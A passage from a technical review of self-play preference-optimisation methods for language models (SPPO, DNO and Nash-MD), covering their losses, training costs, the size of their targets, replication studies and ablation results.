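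SPPO takes little compute by the standards of language-model training. Chen and colleagues repeated it on eight H100 GPUs and reported about 66 minutes per iteration for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Writing and comparing the answers took 49 of those minutes and optimisation took 16. They sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation, so the answers came from the policy's actual distribution, as in the derivation. They used a batch size of 64 and a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

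They also list 18 epochs of training, which is hard to reconcile with 16 minutes. Eighteen passes over 20,000 pairs would take much longer on eight H100s, even at the chips' theoretical top speed. The timing fits one or two passes, and the example command in the published SPPO code uses a single epoch. Anyone copying the settings should check whether "18" sets the length of the learning-rate schedule or the amount of training.

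Wu and colleagues chose their settings by PairRM's win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, and Chen and colleagues picked the checkpoint for the next iteration the same way. This avoids tuning on the final benchmarks and takes very little extra compute. But it uses PairRM both to label the training data and to judge which training run went best. If a setting makes the policy better at exploiting PairRM's bias toward long answers, this procedure will favour that setting. Using held-out prompts protects against memorising particular prompts, but not against errors that PairRM makes on all prompts.

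Wu and colleagues' code has separate scripts for generating, ranking and training. It allows answers of up to 2,048 tokens, about five times as many as PairRM processes. It supports only five samples per prompt, so a developer who wants eight has to change the pipeline, not just a parameter.

### Two comparison samples or five

How carefully does the program need to estimate the win rates? Wu and colleagues tested this by still generating five answers and keeping the best and worst, but estimating each one's win rate from those two answers alone. The winner's estimate becomes

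$$\hat P(y_w \succ \pi_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2} + P(y_w \succ y_l)\Big),$$

where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. In the worked example, where the best answer beats the worst with probability 0.9, the targets change from +240 and −200 to +200 and −200.

Five samples gave better results than two after the first iteration, but the difference shrank in later iterations, and the policy's answers grew less in length with two samples. So the method still works with a crude estimate. Using two samples reduces computation only a little in practice, because PairRM still has to compare all five answers to find the best and worst.

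### How the loss differs from DPO and IPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and identity preference optimization (IPO) also train on a winning and a losing answer. Write $u$ for the winner's log-ratio and $v$ for the loser's. For DPO and IPO the denominator is a reference policy, which the iterative versions update each round. The three losses for one pair are then:

| Method | Loss | Aim |
|---|---|---|
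| DPO | $-\log \sigma\big(\beta(u - v)\big)$ | Widen the gap, with less and less pressure as it grows |
| IPO | $\big(u - v - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Bring the gap to a fixed size |
| SPPO | $(u - a)^2 + (v - b)^2$ | Bring each log-ratio to its own target |

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets, and SPPO's targets are $a = \eta(\hat P_w - \tfrac12)$ and $b = \eta(\hat P_l - \tfrac12)$.

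The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the gap $u - v$. If the winner's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the loser's falls by 30, the gap is 20, the same as if the winner's had risen by 10 and the loser's had fallen by 10. Each loss has the same value in both cases, even though in the first the winner has become over 20,000 times less likely.

A line of algebra shows what SPPO adds:

$$(u-a)^2 + (v-b)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(u-v)-(a-b)\big]^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(u+v)-(a+b)\big]^2.$$

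The first term is an IPO-style loss on the gap between the two log-ratios. The second controls their sum, which DPO and IPO leave unconstrained. With targets of +10 and −10, log-ratios of −10 and −30 make the first term zero and the second term 800.

The missing control over the sum matters because the two answers share one set of parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what a small DPO step does to each log-probability. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the winner's log-probability, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and $g_l$ the same for the loser. Then

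$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big),$$

with $C$ a positive number. If $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 = 1$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2 = 4$ and the inner product is 1.6, the winner changes by $-0.6C$ and the loser by $-2.4C$. The gap widens while both answers become less likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*.

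The problem gets worse when the answers share a lot of text. Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 small on pairs of answers that labelled a tweet as positive or negative. The correct label became more likely when each answer was a single word, but when the same words followed the label in both answers, the correct answer as a whole became less likely, and its probability fell further as the shared ending got longer. Self-play data are prone to this because answers sampled from one policy often share phrasing.

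SPPO can weight the two gradients differently. The winner's weight is $a - u$, its remaining distance to its target, and the loser's is $v - b$. In the numerical example, doubling the winner's weight relative to the loser's changes $-0.6$ and $-2.4$ to $+0.4$ and $-0.8$, so the winner rises and the loser falls. Win rates of 0.9 and 0.3 produce this two-to-one weighting at the start of training. Win rates of 0.7 and 0.1 produce the reverse weighting and make the winner fall further.

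Yuan and colleagues argue that SPPO systematically favours the winner, raising its probability more easily than DPO does and lowering the loser's less easily. Their formula uses log-probabilities where SPPO's loss uses log-ratios, and this affects the conclusion. Both log-ratios start at zero, so if the targets are equal and opposite, SPPO's first step points in the same direction as DPO's. The winner gets extra weight only once the two log-ratios sum to less than zero. With targets of ±400 and log-ratios of −10 and −30, the winner's weight is only 11% larger than the loser's.

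Their experiment is better evidence than the formula. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. SPPO raised the winner's log-probability and lowered the loser's, as Wu and colleagues say their loss should, while DPO lowered both. But the pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the experiment tested the loss and not the whole self-play loop.

It is also not obvious that the winner should always become more likely. Yuan and colleagues note that the ideal behaviour is unclear when both answers come from a model still in training, as they do in SPPO. If all five answers are poor, the winner may be poor too. Raising the winner's probability matters more when the winner comes from an expert or a stronger model, as it often does in DNO.

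### How large the targets are

This is a rough calculation from the formulas, not a measurement from any of the papers. At $\eta = 1000$, an answer with a win rate of 0.9 has a target log-ratio of $1000 \times 0.4 = +400$. Suppose the answer is 300 tokens long and its log-probability under the policy averages −1 nat per token, for a total of −300. Log-probability cannot rise above zero, so it can gain at most 300 nats, which is 100 short of the target even if the model gives this exact answer every time.

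In practice, training stops after a limited number of small updates, about 310 per pass through 20,000 prompts at a batch size of 64. The model isn't meant to get close to the target, which determines how strongly each update pushes the policy rather than where the policy ends up.

The gradient of the loss for one answer is

$$2\,(u - a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The factor in front starts at −800. After the answer has gained 10 nats it is −780, so the update is only 2.5% weaker. As long as log-ratios stay small compared with the targets, SPPO is close to a plain policy-gradient method, which raises each answer in proportion to its win rate minus one half. The squared error is supposed to stop the policy at the target, but at this scale it hardly slows the policy down. The second term in the algebra above, which holds the sum of the log-ratios in place, is also weak.

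This changes what $\eta$ does. If an iteration raises the log-probability of an answer with a win rate of 0.9 by 10 nats, the policy has moved as far as the loss's target at $\eta = 25$. With plain gradient descent, doubling $\eta$ from 1000 would have nearly the same effect as doubling the learning rate, but with an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size, such as Adam, it would have almost no effect. The learning rate and the number of updates then control how far the policy moves, so a developer should tune those first.

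For the loss itself to limit the movement, $\eta$ would need to be much smaller, perhaps in the tens. Recording the log-ratios of winners and losers during training is an easy way to check whether the loss is limiting the movement. It also shows how far a run is from the update in the convergence theorem, which assumes that the policy actually carries out each step.

The insensitivity to exact targets may also explain why two comparison samples did almost as well as five. Targets of +200 and +240 are both far out of reach and push in the same direction.

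### Confident verdicts on similar answers

The push is proportional to the win rate minus one half, so an overconfident preference model acts like a higher learning rate on the pairs it is overconfident about. Chen and colleagues found this overconfidence in PairRM. They used a separate text-embedding model to measure the similarity between each winner and loser, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. PairRM often gave win rates far from one half even when the similarity was above 0.9.

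Their modified method, S-SPPO, shrinks the target when the answers are alike. With similarity $S$, it replaces the win rate by

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - S)\Big(\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big).$$

When two answers have a similarity of 0.95, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.52, which cuts the target from +400 to +20. S-SPPO also adds a loss term that pushes the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. Calculating similarity adds about five seconds to each iteration.

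The altered win rates still sum to one for each pair, so the game remains constant-sum, but its equilibrium can differ from the one under PairRM's original preferences. The embedding model can also misjudge which differences matter. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ by one minus sign, and S-SPPO would then shrink a correct signal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the adjustment can weaken an update but never reverse it.

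### Other implementations

Developers can also run SPPO through general training libraries. *dpo trainer*, a documentation page for the TRL library, lists a version called "sppo_hard" that uses hard labels, treating the winner as certain to win and the loser as certain to lose. This sets the targets at $\pm\eta/2$ whatever the preference model's probabilities are. Poor calibration then does no harm, but a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one, which is the opposite of Chen and colleagues' remedy for nearly identical answers.

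verl's *Recipe* (2025) describes a community implementation in another training library. Its developers, Yuhao Yang and Chenyang Zhao, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, using four GPUs. The score rose from 46.6 to 65.6 after 20 epochs, which is good evidence that the method works outside the original code. verl warns that its scoring may not match the official evaluation, so part of the gain could come from learning the answer format that its grader expects. MATH problems also have definite answers, and correctness cannot form a cycle. The result therefore supports SPPO as a training algorithm, without testing the general preferences that motivated it.

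## Running DNO step by step

DNO aims for the same multiplicative weights update as SPPO, but it trains on the difference between two answers, so it doesn't need to estimate the normaliser. Rosset and colleagues derived this algorithm but ran a different version, DNO-Prct, which uses the ordinary DPO loss and adds a stronger model's answers to the policy's own. The derivation explains only part of what DNO-Prct does, and later experiments suggest that much of its gain depends on the stronger model's answers.

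### The algorithm as derived

An answer's reward in round $t$ is its win rate against the current policy, $r_t(x,y) = P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$. A multiplicative weights update with step size $1/\beta$ gives the target policy for that round, so a large $\beta$ means a small step. Rosset and colleagues write $\eta$ for $\beta$, but their $\eta$ is the reciprocal of SPPO's. This coefficient has the same position in DNO's loss as $\beta$ has in DPO's.

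Rearranging the update gives the reward that would make any given policy $\pi$ the correct result of the update. This *internal reward* is

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_t(x).$$

Training adjusts the policy until its internal reward matches the actual one. The normaliser depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the internal rewards of two answers to the same prompt. That difference is $\beta(u_1 - u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the answers' log-ratios.

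The last step turns both differences into probabilities with the logistic function $\sigma$ and compares them by cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities:

$$L = -z \log \hat z - (1 - z)\log(1 - \hat z), \qquad z = \sigma\big(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2)\big), \quad \hat z = \sigma\big(\beta(u_1 - u_2)\big).$$

The loss is smallest when $\hat z = z$, which means that $\beta(u_1 - u_2)$ equals the difference in win rates.

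In the three-answer example, A wins 56.7% of the time against an even mixture and B wins 46.7%. The difference is 0.1, so the target $z$ is $\sigma(0.1) \approx 0.525$. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is smallest when A's log-probability has gained 0.1 nats more than B's, which is the same change the multiplicative weights update made.

A beats B 90% of the time head to head, but the target is only 0.525 because it depends on how each answer fares against the whole policy. This matters most for A and C, where it reverses the direction of the update. C beats A 70% of the time, but A has the higher win rate against the even mixture, so the loss raises A relative to C. A method that trained on the head-to-head result would raise C relative to A.

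The loss also works for pairs of answers that the current policy didn't generate, although that policy still determines the rewards. If the pairs cover enough of the possible answers and the model can represent the target policy, training should still lead to that policy. In theory, this justifies including a teacher's answers.

### DNO-Prct, the practical version

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and split the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts of about 20,000. Before training, they collected one teacher response to each prompt from GPT-4-Turbo. Each iteration then used a new part and went through these steps:

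1. The current policy writes five answers to each prompt.
2. GPT-4-Turbo scores those answers and the teacher response together, using the six-point rubric.
3. A program pairs winning answers with answers that scored clearly lower.
4. It adds old pairs, up to 30% of those from the previous iteration and 15% of those from the one before.
5. The policy trains on the pairs for at most one epoch with the DPO loss. The reference policy is the one that wrote the new answers.

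They sampled at temperature 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, so the answers came from a somewhat sharpened version of the policy. Answers with a lot of repeated text automatically counted as losers. They used a batch size of 64 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 or 0.05, and found that later iterations needed a lower learning rate.

In step 3, the winner of each pair must score at least 5. The loser must score at least two points lower, or at least one point lower if the policy wrote the winner. Suppose the teacher's response scores 5 and the policy's responses score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The policy's 6 wins against all five other responses, its 5 wins against the 4, 3 and 2, and the teacher's 5 wins against only the 3 and 2, which gives ten pairs in total. If no response to a prompt scores at least 5, that prompt produces no pairs.

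The mix of new pairs changed a lot as the policy improved:

| Iteration | Teacher response beats policy's answer | Policy's answer beats teacher response | One policy answer beats another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 |
| 2 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 |

The teacher supplied half of the winners in the first iteration and 14% in the third. The lower margin for the policy's own winners accounts for some of this drop.

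Adding old pairs, or *replay*, is meant to stop the policy from returning to behaviors that earlier iterations trained out of it. With the counts in the table, the third iteration could add about 40,000 old pairs to its 50,400 new ones. The old pairs keep their original answers, which came from earlier policies. Because the reference policy has changed, each old pair starts again with a log-ratio gap of zero. Training then pushes the two answers further apart, even if an earlier iteration had already separated them.

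### Why the practical loss aims too high

DPO's loss is the derived loss with $z$ set to 1, as if the winner's reward were infinitely higher. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so they can differ by at most 1, and the true value of $z$ cannot exceed $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. It is usually lower. For the answers with win rates of 0.74 and 0.30 in the SPPO example, $z$ is $\sigma(0.44) \approx 0.61$.

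The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap between the log-ratios is proportional to $z - \hat z$, and $\hat z$ starts at 0.5. With the correct target of 0.61, this difference starts at 0.11 and falls to zero when the gap reaches $0.44/\beta$, or 4.4 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. With a target of 1, it starts at 0.5, is still 0.39 at 4.4 nats, and never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimizes the loss.

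*C2-DPO* (2025) analyses the same issue in DPO. It shows that DPO amounts to cross-entropy with hard labels. It also shows that *soft labels*, which leave some weight on the loser, avoid a known weakness of DPO, in which the KL penalty stops restraining the policy. IPO's label for the winner is $\sigma(\tfrac12) \approx 0.62$. The derived DNO loss would use the same label for two answers whose win rates differ by one half, so it already had this protection, which DNO-Prct removed.

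Hard labels also discard the size of the difference between two responses' scores. Tsai and colleagues point out that each iteration starts from its reference policy, so every pair begins with the same gradient weight. For example, a pair scored 6 and 1 begins with the same weight as a pair scored 6 and 4.

Rosset and colleagues knew about the mismatch and defended the approximation with a rescaling argument. Multiply both the rewards and $\beta$ by a constant $c$. The target policy stays the same, because it depends only on $r_t/\beta$, but the loss now has

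$$z = \sigma\big(c\,(r_t(y_1) - r_t(y_2))\big), \qquad \hat z = \sigma\big(c\beta\,(u_1 - u_2)\big).$$

With $c = 10$, the win-rate difference of 0.44 gives a target of 0.988, so rounding it up to 1 does little harm. When the gap reaches its correct size, the push has fallen to about 2% of its starting strength, compared with 78% without rescaling.

But the coefficient in the loss grows too, and by their analysis a larger coefficient means training needs more data to get equally close to the target policy. They therefore kept only pairs with a large margin, for which a smaller $c$ is enough. Reaching a target of 0.95 requires a $c$ of 6.7 when the win rates differ by 0.44, but only 3.7 when they differ by 0.8.

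*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) offers another way to understand $c$. It shows that DPO's $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty divided by the label noise. Rescaling by ten is then equivalent to keeping the same KL penalty and assuming the labels are a tenth as noisy.

The algebra is right, but it fits the actual runs less well. The coefficient a developer sets is $c\beta$, which was 0.1 or less. If $c$ was 10, the underlying $\beta$ was at most 0.01, which corresponds to an $\eta$ of at least 100 in SPPO. At that step size, a single exact update in the three-answer example multiplies A's odds over B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the policy almost always answers A. This rough calculation suggests that the argument justifies a target of 1 only for very large steps, not for the small ones that approach an equilibrium. As with SPPO, the limited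 number of updates probably keeps the policy from moving that far.

Tsai and colleagues also note that a large gap in rubric scores need not mean a large gap in win rates. Suppose that the higher score always wins and equal scores count as half a win. If five answers score 6 and one scores 4, each 6 has a win rate of 60% against the other answers, and the 4 has a win rate of 0%. If the scores are 6, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the 6 has a win rate of 100% and the 4 has a win rate of 80%. The 6 and the 4 are two points apart in both cases, but their win rates differ by 60 percentage points in the first and 20 in the second. Tsai and colleagues add that varying $\beta$ at a fixed margin would test the rescaling argument, but they did not run this test.

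### Iterative DPO under another name?

Wu and colleagues object that DNO-Prct, the practical version of DNO, still follows iterative DPO and uses DPO's loss instead of the loss derived for DNO. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* also treats DNO-Prct as an online version of DPO, and attributes the change of loss to the difficulty of estimating win rates accurately. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), finds that the algorithm closely resembles iterative DPO.

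Rosset and colleagues say the resemblance to DPO is intentional, because DPO is simple and works well. They reply that their design accommodates general preferences, above all by ranking answers on their pairwise win rates. They also argue that the KL term in DNO comes from the learning rule for repeated games, where it limits the size of each step, while DPO inherits its KL term from methods that used it to make sure a policy kept improving. The general framework can also handle cases that iterative DPO cannot, such as a game with a KL penalty. In their view, a carefully designed iterative DPO algorithm could approach the Nash equilibrium of general preferences. In a September 2024 talk, Corby Rosset listed DPO and IPO among the possible losses and called the definition of reward the key insight.

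If the loss is interchangeable, DNO can differ from iterative DPO only in how it labels pairs. The labels can differ when preferences are cyclic. In the three-answer example, ranking by win rate puts A above C, while a head-to-head comparison puts C above A. But GPT-4-Turbo's scores always form an order, so an answer with a higher score also has a higher win rate. Iterative DPO with the same scores and the same rules for choosing pairs would therefore have produced the same training data.

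The critics are therefore right about the experiments, while the reply holds for the algorithm as specified, which uses real pairwise win rates. Testing the difference would require a preference model that produces cycles, with one policy trained on win-rate rankings and another on head-to-head verdicts. Neither Rosset and colleagues nor Tsai and colleagues ran this comparison.

DNO-Prct also differs from online DPO in smaller points of procedure. Tsai and colleagues note that standard online DPO keeps one reference policy throughout and collects pairs in small batches. DNO-Prct replaces the reference policy at every iteration, collects answers to thousands of prompts at a time, and reuses old pairs.

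### An independent re-implementation

In November 2026, Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, published what seems to be the first independent re-implementation of DNO-Prct. They ran the experiments in 2024, so the models are old, but the study tests parts of the procedure that the original paper tried on only one model.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 were trained for three iterations on UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4o wrote the teacher responses, scored the answers and later judged the trained policies. Training updated only small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA), which were merged into the model after each iteration. It used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a batch size of 32.

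Their pairing rule is slightly stricter than the original. A one-point margin is enough only when the policy's answer beats the teacher response, and every other pair needs a two-point margin. The six scores in the earlier example would give eight pairs instead of ten.

Both models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0. In other runs, a larger open-weight model from the same family did the scoring, and the policies kept 62% (Llama) and 82% (Mistral) of the gain in LC win rate against GPT-4o. A developer can therefore do the scoring without a proprietary model. Tsai and colleagues did not record where the teacher responses in those runs came from.

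Their ablations, all on Llama, changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the change in win rate against GPT-4o, in percentage points, compared with a full run that had an LC win rate of 43.9%.

| Change | LC win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher responses | −6.9 | −0.9 |
| No replay | −8.9 | −0.2 |
| No replay, compared with a matched run | −9.9 | −3.5 |
| Teacher response always wins | −8.7 | +0.2 |
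| Only pairs that the teacher won | −5.9 | −3.2 |

Replay has two rows because the run without it started from a different checkpoint, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The fairer figure is −9.9, which compares that run with one that used replay and started from the same kind of checkpoint. Replay also has the most consistent support, since removing it lowered both the LC and the raw win rate against each of the study's two opponents. Tsai and colleagues suspect that a policy returns to old mistakes when it no longer sees old pairs, but they measured only overall scores.

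The evidence on the teacher is less clear. Removing its responses, or always counting them as winners, barely changed the raw win rate. The full run's answers were also the longest in the comparison, averaging 5,324 characters, so its lead depends on a length adjustment that Tsai and colleagues did not validate for answers this long.

The rule that the teacher always wins comes from an earlier method, SPIN. It labels the policy's answers as losers even when the judge prefers them, which happens more often as the policy improves. Rosset and colleagues had also tested both restricted rules. In their third iteration, SPIN's rule would have produced about 100,000 wins for the teacher, but the judge's scores supported only 9,900 such pairs. Like Tsai and colleagues, they found that SPIN's rule gave the lowest LC win rate and the full rule the highest. Their full rule led the teacher-won rule by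 only 1 point on LC win rate but by nearly 6 on raw win rate, whereas Tsai and colleagues found a larger lead on LC win rate than on raw win rate.

Two other settings had little effect on the LC win rate. It varied by no more than 2.1 points, with no trend, across one, three, five and seven samples per prompt. It varied by no more than 2.4 points across minimum score margins from one to five, although the number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. Wider margins mostly lowered the losers' average score, from 3.7 to 0.9, while the winners' average stayed close to 6. Rosset and colleagues had found that some filtering helps. Their offline DPO model had a raw win rate of 11.6% when trained on the 42,000 UltraFeedback pairs with a clear margin, compared with 9.6% when trained on all 63,000 pairs.

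Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so nobody knows how much the results vary between runs. The margin experiments used separate scripts and a cap on training steps, and their run with the standard two-point margin reached 37.7%, compared with 43.9% for the full run with the same margin. Those implementation details, or chance, moved the result by 6.2 points, about as much as removing the teacher did. The choice between two learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points. The effects of replay and teacher responses are probably real because they are large, but a 2-point difference in these experiments means very little. A developer with a limited budget should tune the learning rate before trying different margins or sample counts.

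### Cost and practical problems

The three iterations took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. Each prompt needs one call for the teacher response and one to score all six answers. In each iteration, generating answers took three to four hours, scoring about two hours with parallel requests, and training six to eight hours.

Scoring six answers in one call keeps the number of calls down. Comparing them two at a time would take 15 calls per prompt, or nearly a million for the whole dataset, and twice that to compare each pair in both orders. For this practical reason, DNO-Prct uses rubric scores instead of the pairwise win rates in its specification.

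Rosset and colleagues also did a larger run on 600,000 prompts over six iterations. Each iteration cost about \$6,000 for sampling and \$34,000 for GPT-4's scoring, so the run cost roughly \$240,000 at 2024 prices, before the cost of training. They warn that scoring mistakes carry over into later iterations and can only be fixed by going back to the iteration where they began.

When Tsai and colleagues ran this step, GPT-4o sometimes returned fewer scores than there were answers or numbered them inconsistently, and their program discarded those prompts. They always put the teacher response last, so any bias GPT-4o had for or against the last answer affected the teacher every time. Shuffling the answers would avoid this at no extra cost.

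### Is it still self-play?

In the derived algorithm, a teacher's answers can appear in the training pairs without changing the game, because the reward is still the win rate against the current policy. DNO-Prct goes further. Its specification estimates the reward of a policy's answer from comparisons with the other four samples and the teacher response, which on average gives

$$\tfrac{4}{5}\,P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) + \tfrac{1}{5}\,P(y \succ y_{\text{teacher}} \mid x).$$

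The teacher response never changes, so the second term is a fixed score for each answer, as in ordinary RLHF. DNO-Prct therefore gives self-play four times the weight of reward maximisation in this formula. The rubric scores used in the experiments are further from self-play, because grading an answer against a rubric does not require an opponent.

The ablations suggest that the teacher contributes more than a fifth of the gain. Without its responses, Llama's LC win rate rose by 5.3 points over the starting model, compared with 12.2 for the full procedure. That matched offline DPO, which Tsai and colleagues had trained on UltraFeedback's existing answers, although the two runs differed in other ways too. The run with one sample per prompt is stronger evidence, because all its pairs compared the policy with the teacher, yet it reached 44.9%, a point above the run with five samples. This suggests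 that the procedure depends more on the teacher than on comparisons between the policy's own answers.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that training with a larger model's scores can be seen as *preference distillation*, in which the policy learns the larger model's preferences and, where that model also writes the teacher responses, learns from its answers too. Still, the policy seems to learn mainly from the contrast between better and worse answers, since copying alone does not explain the gains. In Rosset and colleagues' experiments, four epochs of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4-Turbo's answers raised the LC win rate by only 0.9 points, while three iterations of DNO raised it by 11.8.

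To test how much the loop itself adds, they also pooled the pairs from all three iterations, shuffled them, and trained the original model on them for one epoch. This raised the LC win rate by 7.8 points, about two thirds of the gain from the full loop. Repeated updating therefore appears to help, but the comparison is imperfect because the pooled data include answers that only the improved policies could have produced. Tsai and colleagues propose a cleaner control, training offline DPO on the first iteration's pairs for the same number of updates as the full procedure, but they have not run it.

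"Self-play" fairly describes the derived algorithm and the variant without a teacher. DNO-Prct as run is better described as iterative training with a teacher, in which the policy's own answers supply most of the losers and, later on, most of the winners. If Tsai and colleagues' single runs are a guide, a developer whose policy is already as good as any available teacher should expect something closer to the 5.3-point gain than the 12.2-point one.

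## Methods that keep the policy close to its starting model

SPPO and DNO limit how far the policy moves in each iteration, but not how far it drifts over several. Other self-play methods change the game to penalize each player for its distance from a reference policy, usually the model before training. The equilibrium of the new game is a compromise between winning and staying close to that model.

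### The regularised game

Write $\mu$ for the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Munos and colleagues give the player who chooses $\pi$, against an opponent who chooses $\pi'$, the payoff

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu).$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how much a player's payoff falls for each nat of distance from the starting model. The amount subtracted from one player's payoff is added to the other's, so the two payoffs still sum to one.

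To find the equilibrium, hold the opponent fixed. For one prompt, the part of the payoff that the player controls is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \succ \pi') - \tau \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

At the maximum, the player gains nothing by shifting a little probability from one answer to another. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$, which is $P(y \succ \pi') - \tau \ln(\pi(y)/\mu(y)) - \tau$, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the best reply, and setting $\pi' = \pi$ gives the equilibrium condition:

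$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right).$$

Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty has a solution of the same form, but with a fixed reward in place of the win rate, so the right-hand side is known in advance. In self-play, the win rate depends on the policy itself, so an algorithm has to search for a policy that satisfies the condition.

There is only one such policy. If $\pi$ and $\rho$ were both equilibria, neither could get more than one half against the other, so each would get exactly one half, and $\rho$ would be a best reply to $\pi$. But $\pi$ is also a best reply to itself, and the KL penalty makes the best reply unique, so $\pi$ and $\rho$ must be the same.

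The table shows the equilibrium for the three cyclic answers A, B and C when the reference policy gives each a third of the time. The last column is the duality gap in the game without the penalty.

| $\tau$ | A | B | C | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.319 | 0.326 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.392 | 0.225 | 0.383 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.341 | 0.219 | 0.440 | 0.005 |
| No penalty | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0 |

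With $\tau = 1$ the policy barely leaves the reference. The remaining gap has a limit, because the equilibrium condition implies that any opponent $\pi'$ satisfies

$$P(\pi' \succ \pi) \le \tfrac12 + \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)\big].$$

An opponent can beat the regularised equilibrium more than half the time only by going further from the reference policy.

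### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD to solve this game. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes the multiplicative weights update.) Each round starts by mixing the current policy with the reference policy:

$$\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

This is a *geometric mixture*, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities. The new policy is then

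$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)\big).$$

The step starts from the mixture and also uses it as the opponent. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$, $\eta = 1$ and the current policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Mixing in the even reference policy lowers A to 76% and raises B and C to 12% each. C does best against this mixture, so after the update the policy gives A 78% of the time, B 9% and C 13%.

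With a constant step size $\eta$, Nash-MD settles slightly away from the equilibrium because it measures win rates against the mixture rather than the policy. The difference vanishes as $\eta$ shrinks, so the convergence theorem uses decreasing steps. The theorem covers the last iterate, so a developer doesn't need to store earlier policies.

A language model needs an approximation. Sampling whole answers from the geometric mixture would require a normaliser over every possible answer, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' next-token scores and sample one token at a time. This gives a somewhat different distribution and requires running both models. The practical algorithm, Nash-MD-PG, samples $y$ from the policy and $y'$ from the mixture, and takes a gradient step along

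$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\left(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 - \tau \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\right).$$

It also replaces the mixing weight $\eta\tau$ with a separate setting $\beta$, unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. At $\beta = 0$ the policy plays itself, and at $\beta = 1$ it always plays the reference policy.

### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these choices on summarising text. The policy was a T5X-L model already fine-tuned on summaries. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons. Its predictions matched human preferences on about 78% of a test set, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They tried four values of $\tau$ from 0.005 to 0.02, chose 0.008, and trained each policy for 10,000 steps.

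PaLM 2 Large then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match-up. The table gives the win rate against the reference policy, an ordinary RLHF policy, and the self-play policy.

| $\beta$ | Against reference | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
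| 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

A small amount of mixing helped, but large amounts hurt badly. The best mixing value is less certain, because the win rate drops at 0.25 and rises again at 0.375. The 95% confidence intervals, at most 2.3 points either way, account for the sampling of summaries but not for variation between training runs, and the table appears to report only one run per setting.

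The $\beta = 1$ policy was probably under-trained, although Munos and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to the preference model's judgments on its one fixed opponent. In their results, when the training preference model was the judge and the KL penalty was included, this policy scored 93.3% against the reference policy, while the self-play policy scored 98.1%. The $\beta = 1$ policy therefore did worse at the objective it was trained on. A policy learns little from comparisons once it beats a weak opponent almost every time.

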